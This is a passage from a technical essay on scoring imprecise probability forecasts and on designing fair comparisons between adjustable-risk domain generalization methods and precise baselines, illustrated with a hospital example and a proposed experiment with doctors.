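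They also summarise a 2017 result by Miriam Schoenfield that any continuous score either becomes trivial or fails to calibrate forecasts in natural decision problems. These results apply to single-number scores. A score made up of several numbers, compared in a fixed order, can be strictly proper for some forecasters, but it doesn't give a single measure of how good a forecast was.

### Scores that accept a trade-off

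*Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) separates the error of accepting false judgements about which bets are worth taking from the error of missing true ones. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains. A forecaster who puts the probability of rain between 0.2 and 0.4 would buy the ticket for up to 20 cents or sell it for 40 cents or more. If it rains, selling at any price between 40 cents and $1 was a mistake, and refusing to buy at any price between 20 cents and $1 was a missed opportunity.

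| Forecast | Prices at which selling was a mistake | Prices at which not buying was a missed opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.3 | 70 cents | 70 cents |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 60 cents | 80 cents |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 50 cents | 90 cents |

A wider range leads to fewer mistakes but more missed opportunities. Konek's scores take a weighted average of the two, so the weights determine whether a wider range scores better. They make the trade-off explicit, but someone still has to choose them. Konek had already outlined such scores in *IP Scoring Rules* (2019). According to the 2025 paper by Singh, Chau and Muandet, that earlier family relies on the Hurwicz rule, which takes a weighted average of the highest and lowest expected values, and is subject to the limits on truthful reporting that their paper establishes.

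In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) study forecasts for users who plan for the worst case. For single probabilities, good scores and calibration go together, but they find that this can fail for sets. For example, if the probability of rain is between 0.2 and 0.6, the forecast with the lowest worst-case Brier penalty is 0.5, because its penalty is 0.25 whether or not it rains. The same is true for the range 0.4 to 0.9. A cautious user would therefore forecast 0.5 and get the same score from either range, even though only the first is calibrated if it rains on 30% of such days.

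### Telling the forecaster how the range will be used

Singh, Chau and Muandet trace the impossibility to the forecaster's indecision. A forecaster with a set of beliefs can't rank all the possible reports, so they propose that the *decision maker*, the person who will act on the forecast, should help. The decision maker announces an aggregation rule for turning the range into a decision, such as the average or the worst case. The forecaster then receives a fee plus a fixed share of whatever the decision earns:

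score = k · u(a*, o) + c

Here a* is the action the rule selects for the reported range, o is the outcome, and u is the decision maker's utility. If the forecaster also judges reports by the announced rule, no report does better than the honest one.

However, other reports can score equally well. If the decision maker always uses the midpoint, then "0.2 to 0.6", "0.3 to 0.5" and "exactly 0.4" all lead to the same action and the same payment. Singh and colleagues prove that this happens with any decision rule that respects unanimity, meaning that it ranks one action above another whenever that action is better under every distribution in the set.

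Their solution is to keep the exact rule secret. The decision maker announces only a probability distribution over rules and draws one after receiving the report. For a range from l to u, the draw could be a weight w between 0 and 1, and the decision maker would then act on the probability

(1 − w) · l + w · u

Misreporting either limit changes the action for some values of w, so the forecaster must report both limits honestly to get the best possible score at every draw. The score is therefore strictly proper.

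This result assumes that when the decision maker draws w, the forecaster judges the payment by the same w, as if the true probability were at that point in the forecaster's own range. Suppose the forecaster's honest range is 0.2 to 0.6, w is uniform and the payment follows the Brier score. The second column shows how much the expected penalty, judged this way, exceeds that of an honest report. The last two columns show the average penalty over the draws of w once the weather is known.

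| Report | Extra penalty, judged by the drawn w | Average penalty if it rains | Average penalty if dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.6 (honest) | 0 | 0.373 | 0.173 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.363 | 0.163 |
| Exactly 0.4 | 0.013 | 0.360 | 0.160 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.040 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Reporting the honest range is best by the scheme's own criterion, but reporting "exactly 0.4" has a lower average penalty whether or not it rains. A forecaster who cares only about the average payment should therefore report 0.4, whatever the true probability of rain. This follows from the earlier impossibility theorem, because averaging over the draws turns the random score into an ordinary deterministic one. The scheme avoids the theorem by changing how forecasters evaluate their own prospects, which a paid expert might not agree to do.

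A developer has more control over a model than a decision maker has over an expert. With credal labels, the developer could draw w during training, take the corresponding point in both the label and the prediction, and score the predicted point against the label's. The training objective would then include the matching that a human forecaster might refuse to do. The annotators would still need a reason to report honest ranges. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work.

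## What would a fair comparison with precise methods require?

A fair comparison would give every method the same information about the next hospital and the same amount of computation. It would also test how well the person using the model sets λ, because an adjustable model's performance depends on that setting. The 2024 experiments with imprecise risk optimisation (IRO) met none of these conditions.

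### Equal information

If the operator of an adjustable model may use knowledge of the next domain, the operator of a rival method should be able to use the same knowledge to choose among several precise models. In the coloured-digit test with ten training domains, Singh and colleagues matched IRO's λ to the test domain but gave each fixed rival only one model. Choosing between two ordinary models would have done about as well as IRO.

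Different methods need that knowledge in different forms. Suppose a doctor estimates that between 10% and 50% of local patients resemble those of hospital C. For an adjustable model, a cap of 50% corresponds to λ = 1/3, so the software uses g. A Bayesian who considers every share in the range equally likely expects 30% and uses f. If real hospitals cover the range evenly, f has the lower average risk, 0.25 compared with 0.30. But in the worst case, a hospital with a share of 50%, g has the lower risk, 0.30 compared with 0.35. A test that reports only the average or only the worst case would miss one method's advantage.

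The doctor may also know things that can't be expressed as a λ, such as the age of the clinic's scanner. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) argues for using such facts about a domain to adapt the predictions directly. If doctors have such facts, the test should include a competing method that can use them.

A fair comparison also has to limit what information a method may use. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) calls this limit the *leakage boundary*. In its main test of model selection, a method may use labelled training data but no information about the shifted test data. Methods that learn from labelled examples of a similar shift are a separate category. In a comparison of hospital software, methods could be allowed to use a doctor's description of the local patients but no local diagnoses.

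### A well-tuned baseline

ERM is a stronger baseline than it looks. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image collections. Each method got the same number of attempts to find good settings, such as the learning rate. On average, no method beat ERM by more than one percentage point.

They also compared three ways to choose the settings. The first uses held-out cases from the training domains. The second leaves out one training domain at a time and tests on it. The third uses labelled cases from the test domain itself, which they don't consider a valid benchmark. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with invariant risk minimisation (IRM) as an example of a more specialised method.

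| Method and data | Held-out training cases | One training domain left out | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, all seven collections | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| Best other method, all seven | 67.2 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| ERM, coloured digits | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| IRM, coloured digits | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |

On the coloured digits, IRM led ERM by 11.7 points when the researchers chose settings using the test domain, but had no lead when they used held-out training cases. This matters for IRO because λ is also a setting, and the digit test used a λ matched to the test domain.

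*ERM++* (2023) matched or exceeded more complicated methods mainly by improving ERM's training procedure, so the ERM of 2020 is now too weak a baseline for a fair comparison.

Recent benchmarks support a slightly different conclusion, that no method wins consistently. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *HAROOD*, tested 16 methods for recognising people's activities from wearable sensors and found no consistent winner across people, sensor positions, datasets and times. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of data, such as video and sound, and described the gains over ERM as marginal. That is fair for sentiment analysis, where the best method led ERM by one point, but less fair for kitchen videos with sound, where the lead was 5 points (64.9% against 59.8%), and motor faults, where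 it was 8 points (78.2% against 69.9%). However, the method that was best on those kitchen videos came last on the motors. A win for IRO on one dataset would therefore be weak evidence that it would win on another.

These benchmarks mostly rank methods by average accuracy, which puts cautious methods at a disadvantage. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example with two models. One has an error rate of 0.3 in every domain, while the other has 0 in half of them and 0.5 in the rest. ERM picks the second because its average error is lower, at 0.25, and a benchmark based on averages would also rank it first. A doctor who can't accept an error rate of 0.5 in any domain would choose the first model.

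### Which rivals to include

Tuned ERM alone isn't enough, because a win over it could have several explanations. Each of the following rivals tests a different one.

| Rival | What a win for IRO would suggest |
|---|---|
| Well-tuned ERM | An adjustable model is better than one good fixed model |
| Menu of two to five precise models | One network with a λ input is better than a choice of finished models |
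| Adjustable model trained with uniform λ | Choosing the weights over λ adaptively helps |
| Deep ensemble | The gain is more than averaging several networks would give |
| Hierarchical Bayesian model | Leaving the target open is better than a reasonable prior over hospitals |

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of networks that started from different random weights. The Bayesian model treats the training hospitals as a sample from a wider population and learns how much hospitals differ. With only three hospitals, its predictions depend heavily on its prior. The infra-Bayesian agent of May 2026 had a large advantage only over agents with a badly wrong prior, so an advocate of the Bayesian model should be the one to choose its prior, before the test. Advocates of the other competing methods should likewise tune them before the test.

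The menu is the most important comparison for assessing the practical case, and the uniform λ is the most important for assessing IRO as an algorithm. If IRO beat ERM but not these two, the result would support letting the operator choose, without supporting IRO in particular.

### Equal computing and storage

If each step of IRO takes 60 gradients, as in the earlier estimate, one IRO run uses as much computing as 60 ordinary runs of the same length. With the same amount of computing, an engineer could try 20 settings for ERM, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did, and run the whole search three times. Alternatively, the engineer could train a menu of three models, trying 20 settings for each.

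The adjustable model needs less storage than a menu or an ensemble. A menu of three networks takes three times the space of one network, and an ensemble of five takes five times the space and five times the computing for every prediction. No single budget is fair to all the methods, so a test should make two comparisons. In the first, every method gets the same computing for training. In the second, every method gets the same storage, so a method with only one network may use a larger one.

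All methods should also start from the same pretrained weights. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that the usual definition of domain generalization doesn't cover pretraining, even though a pretrained network may already contain information about the supposedly unseen test domain. For example, public medical images used for pretraining may include scans from the test hospital.

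### The whole curve and its reference

A single number can't summarize an adjustable model's performance, so the test should plot each method's score at every λ and report its average and maximum regret. The average depends on how much weight each level gets. In the hospital table, a learner who delivers f to everyone has an average regret of 0.079 if all λ from 0 to 2/3 get equal weight, but 0.135 if all caps from 1/3 to 1 do. The maximum regret is 0.30 either way, but it depends entirely on the most cautious operators. The best weights for the average would come from a survey of real operators.

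*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the distribution of risks across domains is useful for examining any model, however it was trained. A plot of each method's risk at every test hospital would let readers compare the methods by their own rule.

Regret also requires a statement of what was attainable, and the candidates for this reference differ a lot:

- **A separate model for each λ.** This was the reference in the 2024 regressions, but IRO beat it at high λ, so it wasn't the best attainable result.
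- **A model trained on the test domain.** Dong and colleagues use this as a ceiling. On the motor faults it reached 99.9%, while the best method without such data reached 78.2%. Nobody knows how much of that gap a better method could close without data from the test domain.
- **The best model that does tolerably everywhere.** *Rural Readiness* (2026) compares a classifier with those whose error is at most β in every training domain. With β = 0.35, only g qualifies in the hospital table. At a hospital like A, g then has no regret, although its regret compared with f is 0.20.

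A sensible reference for a test of IRO is the best result that any compared method achieves at each λ. Researchers should choose the best method on one half of the test cases and measure its score on the other half. This reference is the same for all methods, though it isn't the true optimum.

### Test domains inside and outside the credal set

On the coloured digits, IRO worked under a reversed colour rule only if the training domains included reversed colours or the objective included a variance penalty. A fair comparison should therefore test methods on domains both inside and outside the credal set, and vary the size of the set.

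For the inside tests, researchers can mix held-out patients from the training hospitals in new proportions. For the outside tests, they can use new hospitals, and then new hospitals with a change that no training hospital had, such as a different type of scanner. They can vary the size of the set by training on three, five or ten hospitals while keeping the test hospitals fixed. If IRO's advantage appears only on artificial mixtures, it will be of little use to a doctor at a new hospital.

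It may not be obvious whether a real hospital is inside the set of mixtures of the training hospitals, but a model's risk there can sometimes show that it is outside. At any mixture, a model's risk must lie between its lowest and highest risk at the training hospitals. Model g has a risk of 0.30 at all three, so if its risk at a new hospital is 0.38 and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, that hospital is outside the set. A risk within the range doesn't prove that a hospital is inside.

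### Fixing λ before seeing the labels

Suppose an adjustable model has 11 settings, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and researchers test them all on the same 500 scans. If the errors at different settings were independent, the best setting would appear about 73% accurate. Errors at neighbouring settings are usually similar, which makes the effect smaller, but choosing the setting λ on the test labels still overstates the model's accuracy.

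Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, measured this effect with five versions of a model that answers geometry questions. They measured the share of problems that a version solves at least 10% of the time. Picking the best version for each problem seemed to raise this share by 0.113 over the best single version. But when they shuffled the right and wrong answers to each problem among the versions, the average gain was still 0.096. When they chose versions on half of the answers and scored them on the other half, the gain fell to 0.020. A menu has the same problem as an adjustable model, so this rule applies to both.

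Operators who fix λ in advance will sometimes choose the wrong value. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, prove a version of this for choosing among saved copies of a network. If two copies disagree about an input, one possible test domain contains only that input, labeled with the first copy's answer, and another contains only that input, labeled with the second copy's answer. Without information about the test domain, no rule can pick the best copy in both. The same argument applies to two settings of λ. A fair test has to count the resulting errors in the adjustable model's score.

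Their experiment also shows how to fix a rule before testing it. They wanted to pick copies with more reliable probabilities without losing much accuracy. Using one image collection, they decided to consider only copies whose accuracy on the training domains was within half a point of the best. They then kept this limit for 360 runs on two other collections. The probabilities became more reliable on average, while accuracy changed by +0.21 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.50. They hadn't fixed one other part of the rule in advance, and they label the comparisons that depend on it as exploratory. Researchers could likewise use one group of hospitals to develop a procedure for setting λ, then test it unchanged on another group.

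### Do operators know their λ?

Singh and colleagues assume that they do, but add that asking operators might yield a range of likely values instead of a single λ. Liu and colleagues also leave the choice of level open, and mention a 2021 study in which Gagne and Dayan estimated people's CVaR levels from a series of choices. Such a method finds the level that best fits a person's past behaviour, which may not be the level they should use for a medical decision.

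Research on risk attitudes suggests that a user's choice of λ may depend on how the question is put. In *The Risk Elicitation Puzzle* (2017), Pedroni and colleagues gave 1,507 people six common tests of risk preference and found that the results were inconsistent from one test to another. In a 1982 experiment, McNeil and colleagues found that even physicians were more likely to choose surgery over radiation for lung cancer when they read survival rates than when they read death rates. A doctor might likewise choose a different λ if the software reports 40% accuracy at hospital C instead of a 60% error rate.

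Concrete choices are probably easier than an abstract number. Suppose a model has a risk of 0.10 at hospitals A and B and a risk of r at hospital C. The engineer asks the doctor how high r can go before the doctor would rather have g, with its risk of 0.30 everywhere. If the doctor's preferences follow CVaR, an answer between 0.30 and 0.70 gives

λ = (0.70 − r) / 0.60

An answer of 0.60 gives λ = 1/6, and an answer of 0.40 gives λ = 1/2. An answer above 0.70 means the doctor accepts a higher average risk for the chance of a very good result, a preference that no λ can represent.

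A second question can check whether CVaR fits the doctor's preferences. This time the model has a risk of 0.10 at hospital A and r at both B and C. A doctor who answered 0.60 before should now answer 0.35. If the answer is 0.45, no single λ fits both answers, and the engineer should look for another rule rather than average the two.

Another option is to ask about a quantile, for example "What error rate should the software stay below at nine hospitals out of ten?" *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* recommends the quantile level as an interpretable setting because it approximates the probability that a model's risk in a new domain stays below the stated value. But the quantile doesn't show how high the error rate is at the tenth hospital. Reading the level as a probability also assumes that new hospitals resemble a random draw from the same population as the training hospitals.

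### What a wrong λ costs

In the hospital table, an error in λ matters only if it crosses 1/6, where the choice switches between f and g. A doctor whose true λ is 0.2 loses nothing by entering 0.9. When an error does cross that point, the cost depends on the true λ:

| Doctor's true λ | Better model | Increase in CVaR score from getting the other one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | f | 0.033 |
| 0.10 | f | 0.015 |
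| 1/3 | g | 0.050 |
| 1/2 | g | 0.133 |
| 2/3 or above | g | 0.300 |

Understating one's caution can therefore lose nine times as much as overstating it. Suppose half of the doctors have λ = 0 and the other half have λ = 2/3 or above. Giving everyone g loses 0.017 on average. An adjustable model loses nothing if all the doctors set it correctly, but if a share e of each group sets λ on the wrong side of 1/6, the average loss is 0.167e. The adjustable model is better on average than giving everyone g only if fewer than 10% of the doctors in each group make this mistake.

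The result is very different if we measure the extra risk at the doctor's own hospital. Suppose half of the hospitals are like A and half are like C, and doctors use λ to indicate which kind they work at. Giving everyone g adds 0.10 to the risk on average, because hospitals like A have a risk of 0.30 instead of the 0.10 they would have with the right setting. A wrong setting adds 0.20 at a hospital like A and 0.30 at one like C, or 0.25 on average. The adjustable model is now better if fewer than 40% of the doctors choose the wrong setting.

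λ is more likely to be useful for passing on knowledge about local patients than for measuring personality. The digit test used it to pass on local knowledge, although the theory describes it as a measure of personality. An experiment with operators has to measure both.

### An experiment with doctors

Researchers could run such an experiment on stored scans without affecting patients. They would need hospitals that contributed no training data and that each have several hundred past scans with confirmed diagnoses. The software would hide these diagnoses until the doctors had made their choices.

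Three doctors at each hospital would receive the same description of the training hospitals and the models' risks there, and would be randomly assigned to different tasks. One would set λ on a slider, and another would choose from a menu of three precise models. The third would only answer questions about the local patients, and a rule fixed in advance would turn the answers into a setting. The researchers would run all the chosen models on the same scans, along with tuned ERM, a cautious fixed model and the other methods being compared. A month later, the doctors would repeat their tasks without seeing their earlier answers.

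Local risk alone can't show whether the doctors got what they wanted, since a cautious doctor may accept more errors on average to avoid a very bad result. So the researchers should also show each doctor two models' results across several hospitals, without naming the models, and ask which one the doctor would prefer to have installed.

The number of hospitals matters more than the number of scans. Suppose the difference in risk between the slider and the best fixed model varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.10. Detecting an average improvement of 0.03 with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about

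(2.8 · 0.10 / 0.03)² ≈ 87 hospitals

An improvement of 0.05 would take about 31. Ten thousand more scans from the same three hospitals would not replace them.

The results would favour imprecise learning if doctors with the slider got lower local risk than the best fixed model gives, or clearly preferred their results, and if their settings were stable after a month. They would count against it if the settings changed at random or if most doctors did better with a fixed model. If the menu did as well as the slider, there would still be a case for leaving the choice to doctors, but little reason to train one adjustable network unless it took fewer resources. If the third doctor's answers led to the best results, the engineers should ask about patients and leave λ out of the interface.

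A later trial would have to include real diagnoses, because doctors can override the software, and a good setting is of little use if they ignore the resulting predictions.

### Benefits that accuracy doesn't measure

Advocates can object that such a test measures only accuracy and leaves out other benefits that may be the reason for choosing the approach. An operator who receives an adjustable model doesn't need the training data, so the hospitals that supplied the data don't have to share their patients' records. The operator also doesn't have to explain their preferences to the engineer or wait for a new model when those preferences change.

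Researchers can measure most of them separately. For privacy, they can have an attacker use the finished model to try to work out whether a particular patient was in the training data, and compare the success rate with guessing. For convenience, they can record how many hours engineers and doctors spend agreeing on a model, and how long it takes to get a working replacement when preferences change. To test whether doctors understand the attitude to risk they have chosen, researchers can ask them to predict where the model will make most of its errors.

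The menu has most of these benefits too. It also keeps the training data private, and a doctor can switch between its models in seconds. It may be easier to approve, because a hospital can check three models one by one, whereas a slider has a continuous range of settings. The test should therefore record how much work it takes to check each product as well as to train it.
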